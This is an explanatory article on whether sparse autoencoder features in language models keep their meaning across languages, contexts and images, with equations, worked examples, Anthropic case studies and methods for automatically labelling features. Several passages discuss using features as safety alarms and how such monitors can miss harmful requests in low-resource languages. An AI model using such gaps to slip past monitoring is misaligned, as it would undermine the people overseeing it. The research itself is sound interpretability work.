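# Do sparse autoencoder features in language models mean the same thing across languages, contexts and images?

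## What a sparse autoencoder feature is, and four senses in which it can be consistent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to study a larger one. A language model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text, and an SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few parts, called features, chosen from thousands or millions. Ideally each feature stands for one concept a person could name, such as a city, a grammatical tense or a bug in a program. People use features to see what a model is representing, to change its behaviour and to watch for dangerous requests or outputs.

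Those uses assume that a feature means the same thing wherever it appears. Suppose a feature fires on requests for help with a crime, and a company uses it to trigger an alarm. If the feature fires on such requests in English but not in Swahili, in plain words but not in slang, or in typed text but not in a photograph of a note, the alarm will miss some requests, and nobody will discover this by reading English examples. Whether features have such gaps is an empirical question, but the answer also depends on what "the same" means.

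### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both modules add their output to the vector they receive. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

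$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that comes in, $h_\ell$ the vector that goes out, and $h'_\ell$ the vector after the attention module has added its share. The running total is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, and this is what most SAEs take apart. An activation reflects context as well as the token itself: "bank" has one activation after "river" and another after "savings".

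A single neuron, one of the many numbers inside the model, usually doesn't correspond to a single concept. Neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that each one responds to several unrelated things. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random SAE features in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts and were much harder to interpret than the features.

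Two hypotheses offer a way around the problem. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any neuron. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum,

$$h \approx \sum_j a_j v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the direction of concept $j$ and $a_j$ is how strongly that concept is present. The superposition hypothesis adds that there are more such directions than the activation has numbers. They cannot all be perpendicular, so they overlap a little, and each neuron takes part in many of them.

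*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of why this can work. Three concepts are represented by vectors of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of the activation with a concept's vector (the sum of the products of matching entries) gives a reading of that concept's strength. If only one concept is present, at strength $t$, its reading is $t$ and the other two are $-t/2$. Setting the negative readings to zero then recovers the strengths exactly, even though three concepts share two dimensions. Superposition is useful only when few concepts are present at once. If all three are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, just as it would be if none were present.

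Neither hypothesis is established for large models. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because rotating two perpendicular concept directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both concepts even when there are no more concepts than neurons. Barez and colleagues list representations that are not linear, and treat linearity, on which SAEs rely, as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

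### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the active features. In the form that Templeton and colleagues use,

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ the rebuilt version of it. $M$ is the number of features in the dictionary, the full set that one SAE learns. $f_i(x)$ is the activity of feature $i$, a number that is zero or positive; the feature fires when it is above zero. The vector $e_i$ holds the encoder's weights for feature $i$, and the number $b_i$ is its bias, which shifts the point at which the feature begins to fire. The vector $d_i$ is the feature direction, which the decoder adds in proportion to the feature's activity. The vector $c$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts $e_i$,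 $b_i$, $d_i$ and $c$ to make the following loss small on average over a large sample of activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty on total activity, which pushes most features to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The loss has no term for concepts or languages. If one feature covers "bridge" in both English and Korean, that is because sharing it helped to rebuild activations with little total activity.

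Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, the largest with about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the features did not capture up to 35% of it.

SAEs differ mainly in the function that turns the encoder's raw scores into activity:

- ReLU keeps a positive score and turns a negative one into zero.
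- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced for SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*, leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and otherwise turns it into zero.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ highest scores for a token and turns the rest into zero.

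The newer functions address a known defect of the ReLU version. Its loss penalizes the size of the activity as well as the number of active features, so the SAE learns to underestimate how strongly a feature is present. JumpReLU SAEs penalize only the number of active features, and TopK SAEs need no penalty because $k$ fixes that number.

### A worked example

In a small example, each activation has two numbers and the SAE has two features. The encoder and decoder share their weights, so $e_i = d_i$, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), and the offset $c$ is zero. The feature directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, both of length 1, and both biases are $-1.5$.

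The activation $2 \cdot (1, 0)$ contains only the first concept, at strength 2. Given this input, the first feature scores $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$ and fires. The second scores $1.2 - 1.5 = -0.3$, which ReLU turns into zero. Without the bias, the second feature would have fired at 1.2 because the two directions overlap. But the bias also shrinks the rebuilt activation to $(0.5, 0)$, a quarter of the right length.

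Now suppose the same concept appears in another language at strength 1.4, so the activation is $1.4 \cdot (1, 0)$. The first feature scores $-0.1$ and the second $-0.66$, so neither fires. A researcher who counts firings will record a miss, although the concept's direction is the same.

A real change of direction can have the same effect on the first feature. If the second language places the concept along $(0.6, 0.8)$ at the full strength of 2, the first feature scores $-0.3$ and stays inactive, while the second activates at 0.5. The table gives the activations of the first and second features in each case. The JumpReLU column uses a threshold of 1.5 and the TopK column uses $k = 1$, both without a bias.

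| Activation | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 \cdot (1, 0)$ | 0.5 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| $1.4 \cdot (1, 0)$ | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1.4 and 0 |
| $2 \cdot (0.6, 0.8)$ | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |

JumpReLU corrects the understated strength but still misses the concept when it is weak. TopK avoids this miss only because no other feature competes for the single place. If the second concept is also present at strength 1.8, TopK keeps the first feature when the first concept has strength 2 (3.08 against the second feature's 3.0) but drops it at strength 1.4 (2.48 against 2.64). So all three functions can miss a concept that a model represents more weakly in some languages.

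Something like this seems to happen in practice. Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, compared feature activity across ten languages in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Mean activity in a group of medium- and low-resource languages, including Hindi and Malayalam, was lower than in high-resource languages, by 26% at layer 6 and 20% at layer 25. The model's full activations, though, stayed fairly similar to the English ones. The phrases were short English fragments that already fired the feature strongly, and they were machine-translated, so translation errors could explain part of the gap. The average also doesn't distinguish a feature that stops firing on some phrases from one that fires more weakly on all of them.

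### Four senses of consistency

A feature can be called consistent in four senses: (1) the same feature fires wherever its concept appears, (2) the model represents the concept with the same direction everywhere, (3) the feature's label still predicts when it fires, or (4) changing the feature has the same effect on the output. Each sense needs its own test because a feature can be consistent in one and not in another.

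Consistent firing is the easiest to check. Researchers can give the model the same content in two forms and see which features are active on both. If a feature is inactive on one form, this test doesn't establish why, as the worked example shows.

Consistency of direction is more a question about the model than about the SAE, because a feature has only one direction, fixed when training ends. To study it, researchers extract a concept's direction separately in each language and compute the cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, did this without an SAE for a single concept in Qwen3-32B. In each of 31 languages, they subtracted the model's average activation when it plays a role from its average when it answers as the default assistant. Similarity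 to the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate English runs agreed at 0.969 and two Swahili runs at 0.886, so noise explains little of the Swahili figure. The vectors also tended to be longer in languages with more text on the web. A cut-off calibrated on English put the default assistant state of all 30 other languages on the wrong side. Both causes of a miss in the worked example are therefore present for this concept.

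A label is a short description of a feature, usually written by a language model from the texts that activate the feature most. The label can be wrong even if the feature is perfectly consistent. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" received a high score. That explanation is too broad, and someone who trusted it would think the feature was inconsistent because it doesn't fire on other uses of "stop".

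Measuring a feature's effect requires an intervention. In steering, a researcher raises the feature's activity and looks at what the model writes; in ablation, the researcher removes the feature. The inputs that activate a feature are a poor guide to its effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, describe a feature that fires strongly on the word "primary", but strong steering with it only made the model repeat "school". Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, studied 215 features of Gemma-2-2B and found that in 70.7% of them, what fired the feature differed in meaning from what it promoted. Most of these mismatched meanings were still closely related. For example, a feature that fires on tourism promotes names such as Malibu and Kauai. In 7%, the researchers could establish no link, as with a feature that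 fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". A language model made the classifications and the researchers reviewed them. A stricter or looser definition of "same meaning" would change the 70.7% considerably.

A feature's effect is consistent if it stays the same when the language or context changes, even if it doesn't match what triggers the feature. Effects can be more consistent than the geometry would suggest. When Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B strongly towards the assistant persona in nine languages, the English direction cut the rate of help with harmful requests about as much as each language's own direction did. When they steered the other way, the own-language direction raised that rate by 2.1 percentage points more than the English one. Shi and colleagues place six claims about a feature on a scale from "the activation contains this information" to "this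 feature explains the computation". Evidence that a feature fires in ten languages is low on that scale, and doesn't show whether the model uses the feature in any of them.

### Specificity and sensitivity

Two rates describe how well firing tracks a concept. Specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature fires. Sensitivity is how often the feature fires when the concept is present. (Statisticians would call them precision and recall; "specificity" has another meaning in medical testing.)

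Suppose 100 sentences out of 1,000 mention a certain bridge. A feature that fires on 20 sentences, all about the bridge, has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 20%. A feature that fires on 500 sentences, including all 100 about the bridge, has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 20%. If the first feature's 20 sentences are the only English ones among the 100, it misses the bridge in every other language, yet its specificity is still 100%. People usually interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it fires, which can reveal its specificity but not its sensitivity.

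Specificity and sensitivity also trade off. In the worked example, a bias of $-1$ instead of $-1.5$ would let the first feature fire on the fainter concept, at $1.4 - 1 = 0.4$. But the second feature would then fire at 0.2 on $2 \cdot (1, 0)$, where its concept is absent. Templeton and colleagues saw the same tendency in Claude 3 Sonnet: strong firing matched the proposed concept closely, and weak firing was less reliable. They measured specificity by having another model grade about 1,000 firings of each of four features. They reported that sensitivity was more difficult to measure, because it is hard to produce an unbiased set of texts about a concept.

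Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested without labels how reliably features fire on similar texts. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many fired the feature. In an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that a label predicted their firing well. Of these, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of a set of 62 texts that had failed to fire their feature indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for texts that did fire it, so poor imitations don't explain the failures. The share of poor features is small, but the test was easy. It used close imitations, which change a text much less than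 translation does, and left out rare features and those that need long stretches of context.

One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a narrow feature replaces a broader one on some of the inputs where the broader one should fire. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that doesn't fire on "short" because a feature for that one word fires instead. Cunningham and colleagues found a milder split in a small model, where one feature fired only on apostrophes but not on all of them, and other features covered the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't". A dictionary could split a concept by language in the same way. Each resulting feature would be highly specific, but none would be sensitive to the concept as a whole.

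### Models that take images

What a feature shared between text and images means depends on the kind of model. In a language model that accepts images, a vision encoder cuts the image into patches and computes a vector for each. A trained map called a projector then turns these vectors into image tokens, which are vectors of the same length as those for text. The image tokens pass through the same layers as the words, so a researcher can use one SAE to check whether a feature fires both on the word "bridge" and on patches that show a bridge. A joint embedding model such as OpenAI's CLIP, which is not a language model, has one encoder for images and another for captions. Training pulls the vector for a whole image towards the vector for its matching caption. An SAE on such a model reads one vector per image or caption, and a feature that fires on both partly reflects what the training rewarded.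 A feature that fires on both in a language model is more informative about how that model connects words and images, because training to predict text does not directly require the two to have similar activations.

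## Case studies of single features

The claim that features keep their meaning across languages, and from text to images, goes back to Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues published it on the company's website in May 2024 and on arXiv two years later. They described the features as "highly abstract: multilingual, multimodal, and generalizing between concrete and abstract references". Most of the evidence for this comes from examining single features closely.

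The team trained all three SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In the largest, 65% of the features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, but the SAEs were trained only on activations from text, so their training did not reward features for firing on photographs.

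### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature comes from the largest dictionary and fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The team found such features mainly by entering a phrase and seeing which features fired most strongly. This feature ranked first on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". It was followed by a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges (including the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke"), and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. So a single word can activate several features of different breadth, and if one of them doesn't fire on a translation, another may.

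To measure specificity, the team took about 1,000 of the feature's firings from the SAE's training data and asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade them:

- 0: the text has nothing to do with the bridge.
- 1: the text is only vaguely related, or the related part is not near the word on which the feature fired.
- 2: the word is loosely related to the bridge, or the text near it is related.
- 3: the feature cleanly picks out the word on which it fires.

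The feature's strongest activations all matched its label closely. Some weaker activations were on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. The team checked by hand some of the grades for how well the text matched the label. But the grades don't measure how often the feature failed to fire on relevant text, because the grader saw only text on which it had fired.

Templeton and colleagues came closest to testing for misses when they checked the feature in other languages. They used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In all six, this feature had the highest average activity of any in the dictionary, which is a much stronger result than firing somewhere in the sentence. The feature also can't depend on one string of letters, because the Greek sentence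 spells out the sound of the English name, while the Russian and Vietnamese ones translate it.

Still, six sentences are very few. A feature that misses 39% of the sentences about its concept would have a 5% chance of missing none in a random sample of six, since $(1-0.39)^6 \approx 0.05$. These sentences were not a random sample, either. Each one defines a world-famous structure and names San Francisco or California. A passing mention, a nickname or a language with little text on the web would be a harder test.

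The feature also fires on photographs of the bridge. The team chose its images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. Some features fire strongly on almost any image, so the researchers discarded every feature that was also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. Among the rest, the Golden Gate Bridge feature ranked first, followed by two features that both fire on descriptions of San Francisco and on its phone numbers, and then one for landmarks and nature trails. The bridge feature's rank therefore depends on a filter that the language check didn't need. But if the photograph had matched the bridge feature by chance, three related features would be unlikely to rank just below it, so the photograph does seem to produce an activation similar to those for text about the bridge.

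Finally, the team steered the model by holding the feature's activity at a fixed value on every token. In the notation of the SAE equations, this changes the activation $x$ to

$$x' = x + \bigl(k\,m_i - f_i(x)\bigr)\, d_i$$

where $m_i$ is the feature's highest activity in the SAE's training data and $k$ is the chosen multiple. The part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild stays as it was. At $k = 10$, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. With Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the public could talk to a steered version for 24 hours.

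This is good evidence that raising the feature to strengths that do not occur naturally changes what Claude writes about. The team usually had to steer features beyond their observed range to get an interesting result. They suspected this was because a feature normally fires together with related ones, while steering raises it alone. The published conversations are in English, so they don't test whether the effect is the same in Korean.

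The effect may not be stable even within English. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to reproduce the demonstration by steering Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, with an Eiffel Tower feature. At a steering strength of 8, the model described itself as a large metal structure when asked who it was, but showed no obvious effect when asked for business ideas. At 11, it answered the first question with repetitive gibberish and mentioned the tower in its answer to the second. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, also reproduced basic feature extraction and steering in a Llama 3.1 model, and found the results sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context. These experiments used other models and SAEs, so they don't show that the Claude feature was equally fragile.

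### Features for bugs and for addition

The team ran more controlled tests on two features from the smallest dictionary, changing a piece of code slightly and checking whether the feature still fired. One feature responds to errors in code. The first example was a function that should add `left` and `right` but misspells `right` as `rihgt`. The other feature responds to functions that add numbers, and most of its tests involve a function called `bar`.

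| Feature | Input | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Code error | `rihgt` in Python, C or Scheme code | Yes |
| Code error | "turn rihgt" in English directions | No |
| Code error | Division by zero in Python | Yes |
| Addition | `bar`, defined as `x + y` | Yes |
| Addition | `bar`, defined as `x * y` | No |
| Addition | `bar`, which calls a function that adds | Yes |
| Addition | `bar`, which calls a function that multiplies | No |

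The code-error feature doesn't simply detect typos, since it did not fire on the typo in the English directions but did fire on the division by zero, which contained no typo. In web text it also fired on array overflows, writes to a null pointer and false assertions such as `1==2`. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at three times its maximum, Claude invented an error message for correct code. When they held it at minus five times the maximum, Claude responded to code with a real bug by giving the output that working code would have produced. They did not claim that the feature covers every error, and suspected that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

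The code-error feature was the only concrete example the team had found of a feature that spans many programming languages. They found that features for elements of Python syntax carried over to some extent to Java, a related language, but not to Haskell, a more distant one. Some of these gaps may be correct, since a piece of Python syntax need not have a counterpart in Haskell. Still, features in the same dictionary can differ a lot in how widely they apply across programming languages.

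The addition tests separate meaning from form more cleanly than any test in the bridge study. The feature's activation changes with the function's behavior, even though the name `bar` stays the same. In the last two rows of the table, both versions of the code contain a plus sign and a multiplication sign, so neither symbol explains the difference. The team then held the feature at five times its maximum while Claude read a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. The examples are in Python, so they don't show whether the feature would also respond to addition in Haskell.

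Matches between code and images are harder to judge. A feature for security vulnerabilities in code also fires on images of people bypassing security measures. Another, for backdoors in software, fires on images of hidden cameras and of jewelry that conceals a USB drive, but a hidden camera is a backdoor only by analogy. If researchers can broaden a feature's label after seeing which images make it fire, many images can count as matches. The addition test did not have this problem, because anyone can say in advance which functions add.

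### Pictures written as text

In *Circuits Updates* (October 2025), Tarng, Goel and Kauvar of Anthropic reported a similar kind of generalization in newer models. They studied pictures made of text, using ASCII art, which arranges keyboard characters into a picture, and SVG, a code format that lists shapes with their positions, sizes and colors. They removed all comments and descriptions from the code so that nothing named the parts of the drawing. In Claude Haiku 3.5, one feature fired on the eyes of an ASCII face, on the circles for the eyes in an SVG face, and on prose about eyes in several languages. In a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, features for eyes, mouth and nose fired on both an ASCII face and the SVG code for a dog.

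Tarng and colleagues call these features cross-modal, but Claude received only text characters, so the results do not show whether the same features would fire on a photograph of an eye. They do show a feature responding to an eye that no word in the input mentions.

The eye feature's response depended heavily on what came before. An `@` sign activated it only if the top lines of a head appeared above. In SVG code, a circle for the face had to come first, and the feature stopped firing when the researchers moved the eyes before the rest of the face. In the code for a dog that a person had drawn, the nose came before the eyes, and no nose feature fired. One fired after the researchers moved the line for the nose below the lines for the eyes.

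Moving a line of SVG code leaves the picture unchanged unless the shapes overlap, so the feature fails to activate on essentially the same content. The simple explanation is that a language model processes text in order, so its activation at the code for the nose cannot contain information about eyes that come later. The same feature may therefore be inactive in one case because the model cannot yet identify the object, and in another because the model represents the object differently.

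The features also produced false positives. When the researchers moved the curves for the dog's mouth away from its eyes, the mouth feature fired most strongly on the collar, a rounded red rectangle. The influence of superficial details is less clear, because the note describes the eye feature as sensitive to the color of SVG circles but later describes such features as quite resilient to changes in color. It gives no numbers to settle this.

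The team also tested the effects of steering features by giving Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiling face and asking for a similar drawing. Steering negatively with a "say smile" feature produced a frown, and weaker negative steering produced a straight mouth. Steering positively with a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. The researchers had found these features by entering plain sentences about smiles and cats, so an effect predicted from prose carried over to code. Features that make a word more likely to come next worked better than features that fire on the concept itself.

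The researchers asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. They did not count how many features keep the same meaning across formats and how many do not.

### The objection about weak firing

A feature usually gets its name from the texts that activate it most. Huben (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objected that such a name misdescribes most of what the feature does. Judging by eye from the published graph, Huben estimated that fewer than 10% of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's firings are strong enough to fit its name. Claude 3 Opus graded the median firing as irrelevant to the bridge. This matters in practice because a company that shut down an AI whenever a "code error" feature fired would get many false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but also miss real errors.

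Templeton and colleagues had already offered several answers in the original paper, published about two weeks earlier. They argued that the strongest firings influence the model's behavior most and that very weak ones may not mean much. They also found that setting weak activity to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstructed activations much worse. Some weak firings do have a recognizable link to the label. For example, a feature for transit infrastructure fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use.

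How much the weak firings matter depends on how one counts them. Suppose 90 of 100 firings are at 5% of the maximum and 10 are at 80%. Weak firings are then 90% of the count, but the ten strong ones supply 64% of the total activity, and 97% if one squares each value first, as the SAE's error term does with the feature's contribution. Huben's estimate and the team's reply can therefore both be right. The weak firings can mostly be ignored when measuring what the feature contributes to the rebuilt activations, but they would still set off an alarm that triggers at any activity above zero.

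The team did not establish why the weak firings occur. The strength of a firing might reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how close the text is to a central example of it. In either case, weak firings are informative and the label is correct. Weak firings might instead be partly noise, either because the SAE separates concepts imperfectly or because overlapping directions interfere. The label might also be slightly wrong, which would support Huben. Ronge and colleagues struggled to tell features with similar themes apart, and their title refers to a coffee feature that also fires on coffins, presumably because the words have similar spellings.

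The problem is worse for some features than others. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) sorted features into five groups by their accuracy on an interpretability test. The best group stayed accurate from the strongest firings to the weakest, while accuracy in the other groups fell more sharply.

A threshold removes weak firings whether they are irrelevant or correct. Sin and colleagues found lower average activity in languages such as Hindi and Malayalam than in high-resource ones, so a threshold that removes noise in English could also remove correct firings in Hindi. The feature would then look more specific but become less consistent across languages.

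### From single cases to rates

A single case can show that a certain kind of feature exists. The bridge feature shows that an SAE doesn't always learn a separate feature for each language, and the addition feature shows that features don't only track particular words. But Templeton and colleagues chose features whose meaning is easy to state, and warned that these features are not representative. They also had Claude 3 Opus label 100 random features and predict their activations from those labels, which it did much better than for 100 random neurons. They reported no such random sample for languages or images, so they give no figure to support their statement that "many" features are multilingual and multimodal.

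The bridge is also a favorable case because it is famous enough to appear often in the training text. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept was more likely to have its own feature the more often its name appeared in the training text. The team estimated that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features. If rare wordings of a concept behave like rare concepts, coverage will be worst for the languages with the least text, but the study did not test this.

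Templeton and colleagues presented the Wikipedia sentences only as a basic check and left sensitivity, or how often a feature fires when its concept is present, to later work. Sensitivity is hard to test with labels because a label can be too broad. If the feature that fires on "don't stop" is labeled "stop", a test based on that label would wrongly count a miss when the feature doesn't fire on other uses of "stop". The more abstract the concept, the harder it is to tell false misses from real ones. Some later work, such as that of Tian and colleagues, measures sensitivity without labels.

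A feature for a concept with a fixed name is easy to test in part. Huben suggested searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activity on every occurrence. Repeating the search with the Greek or Vietnamese name would give a first estimate of how often the feature fails to activate on the name in each language, including in sentences that mention the bridge only in passing.

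## How language models label and score features

Searching for a fixed phrase works for the Golden Gate Bridge, but a dictionary with millions of features is too large for people to choose phrases by hand. Researchers therefore have one language model label each feature and another check the label. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI, where they used GPT-4 to explain single neurons of the older GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues soon applied it to SAE features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version that can handle whole dictionaries. The procedure has five steps:

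1. Run the model on a large sample of text and record where each feature fires.
2. Select some of the texts on which the feature fired.
3. Ask a language model, the explainer, what these texts have in common. Its answer is the label.
4. Give the label and a new set of texts to another model, the scorer, which predicts from the label where the feature fires.
5. Compare the predictions with the feature's real activity. The agreement between them is the score.

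A high score means the label predicts the feature well on texts like those in the sample. OpenAI warned that high-scoring explanations "could do very poorly on out-of-distribution texts" because they only describe a correlation. If the sample is in English, a Korean text is out of distribution.

### Which texts the explainer reads

Most pipelines show the explainer the texts that activate the feature most strongly. For example, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) used the ten strongest, each 32 tokens long. Paulo and colleagues also used 32-token excerpts, but showed 40 and compared several ways of choosing them.

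The choice of examples shown to the explainer can change a feature's label considerably. Given the strongest examples of one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the explainer described buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Given examples from the whole range of activity, it added "buff" and the television character Buffy. The scorer judged 93% of texts correctly with the broader label and 74% with the narrower one. For another feature, the strongest examples worked better, leading to a clear label about food and leftovers (89%), while the wider sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles (54%). Across more than 500 features, the two approaches had similar median scores of 0.72 and 0.74, although their scores on individual features could differ greatly.

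Choosing the strongest texts can also exclude some languages. If a feature fires strongly on English and weakly on Hindi, its ten strongest texts may all be English even when the corpus contains both. Usually the corpus is almost entirely English anyway. Van der Ben and colleagues worked mainly with the Pile, a mostly English collection, as did Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) in *FADE*. An explainer given ten English texts about bridges cannot determine whether the feature fires on bridges in general or only on bridges in English.

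Puri and colleagues point to another possible bias. A language model might name only the concept when a feature fires on it in English, but add the name of the language when a feature fires on it in another language. A feature that fires only on bridges in English would then be labelled "bridges", which overstates what it covers, while an equally narrow feature for Swahili would be labelled "bridges in Swahili". They list this as a limitation but do not measure how often it happens.

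The corpus also determines which features get a label. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the 131,000 features in a Gemma 2 9B SAE never fired on 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a web corpus. Only 1% never fired on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data. By the same logic, a feature that fires only on a language missing from the sample would seem dead.

### Simulation

Simulation is the original score. The scorer predicts the feature's activity at every token, often on a scale from 0 to 10, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activity:

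$$r = \frac{\sum_t (p_t - \bar p)(a_t - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t - \bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}}$$

Here $p_t$ is the prediction for token $t$, $a_t$ is the real activity, and the bars stand for averages. The score runs from $-1$ to 1, and guessing would score 0. Cunningham and colleagues listed the first five features from an early layer of a small model. The label for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, a label for legal terms scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored $-0.11$.

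A label gets a high simulation score if it identifies the right tokens and their relative strengths, but an overly broad label can also score well. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and several colleagues work, points out that if the "don't stop" feature is labeled "stop", a scorer could mark the word in every context and still get a high correlation. This can happen because researchers usually run simulation on a mix of random texts and the texts that activate the feature most strongly, and few of these contain "stop" where the feature is inactive.

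Correlation is also unaffected by overall scale. If a feature fired on every Hindi token at 74% of the strength it would have in English, its simulation score on the Hindi texts would not change.

A good simulation score is weak evidence that a label is right. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons. Even the 0.6% of explanations that GPT-4 scored highest were far from faithful to what the neurons did.

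### Detection, and a worked example

In detection, the scorer reads a whole text and decides whether it fits the label. Paulo and colleagues gave the scorer 100 texts that activate each feature, spread evenly over ten levels of activation, and 100 that don't. Detection takes much less compute than predicting the feature's activation on every token, and sampling across levels tests the label on weak activations as well as strong ones.

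Suppose the label is "the Golden Gate Bridge" and the scorer reads ten English texts, five of which activate the feature. It accepts four of those five and one of the others. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, precision is the share of accepted texts that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating texts that the scorer accepts:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{4+4}{10} = 0.8, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{4}{4+1} = 0.8, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{4}{4+1} = 0.8$$

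Van der Ben and colleagues instead report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the scorer rates a random activating text above a random non-activating one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. When the scorer answers only yes or no, the AUC is the average of the share of activating texts it accepts and the share of non-activating texts it rejects, which is also 0.8 here.

A label's precision and recall measure how well it predicts the feature's firing, whereas specificity and sensitivity measure how well the feature detects the concept. If the scorer judges correctly, the label's recall estimates the feature's specificity, because both are the share of firings where the concept is present. The label's precision corresponds to the feature's sensitivity, although precision also depends on the mix of texts in the test.

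Scores on English texts don't measure how a feature behaves in other languages. One feature might fire on the bridge in both English and Korean, and another only in English. They would behave identically on the ten English texts and get the same scores. The example can be extended with ten Korean texts, five of them about the bridge, where the scorer again accepts four of those five and one of the others.

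| Texts | Feature | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 English | Either | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 English, 10 Korean | Fires in both languages | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 English, 10 Korean | Fires only in English | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The scorer predicts that ten texts will activate the English-only feature, but only four do. Precision falls by half while recall stays the same, so a test that reports only recall would not reveal the problem.

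Switching to a multilingual corpus would not be enough to catch it. Researchers usually pick the non-activating texts at random, and most concepts are rare. If one text in 1,000 is about the bridge, 100 random texts have only about a 10% chance of including one, in any language. The test needs texts that are about the concept but don't activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues suggest looking for difficult cases among texts that activate similar features, and translations would be another source.

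### Fuzzing

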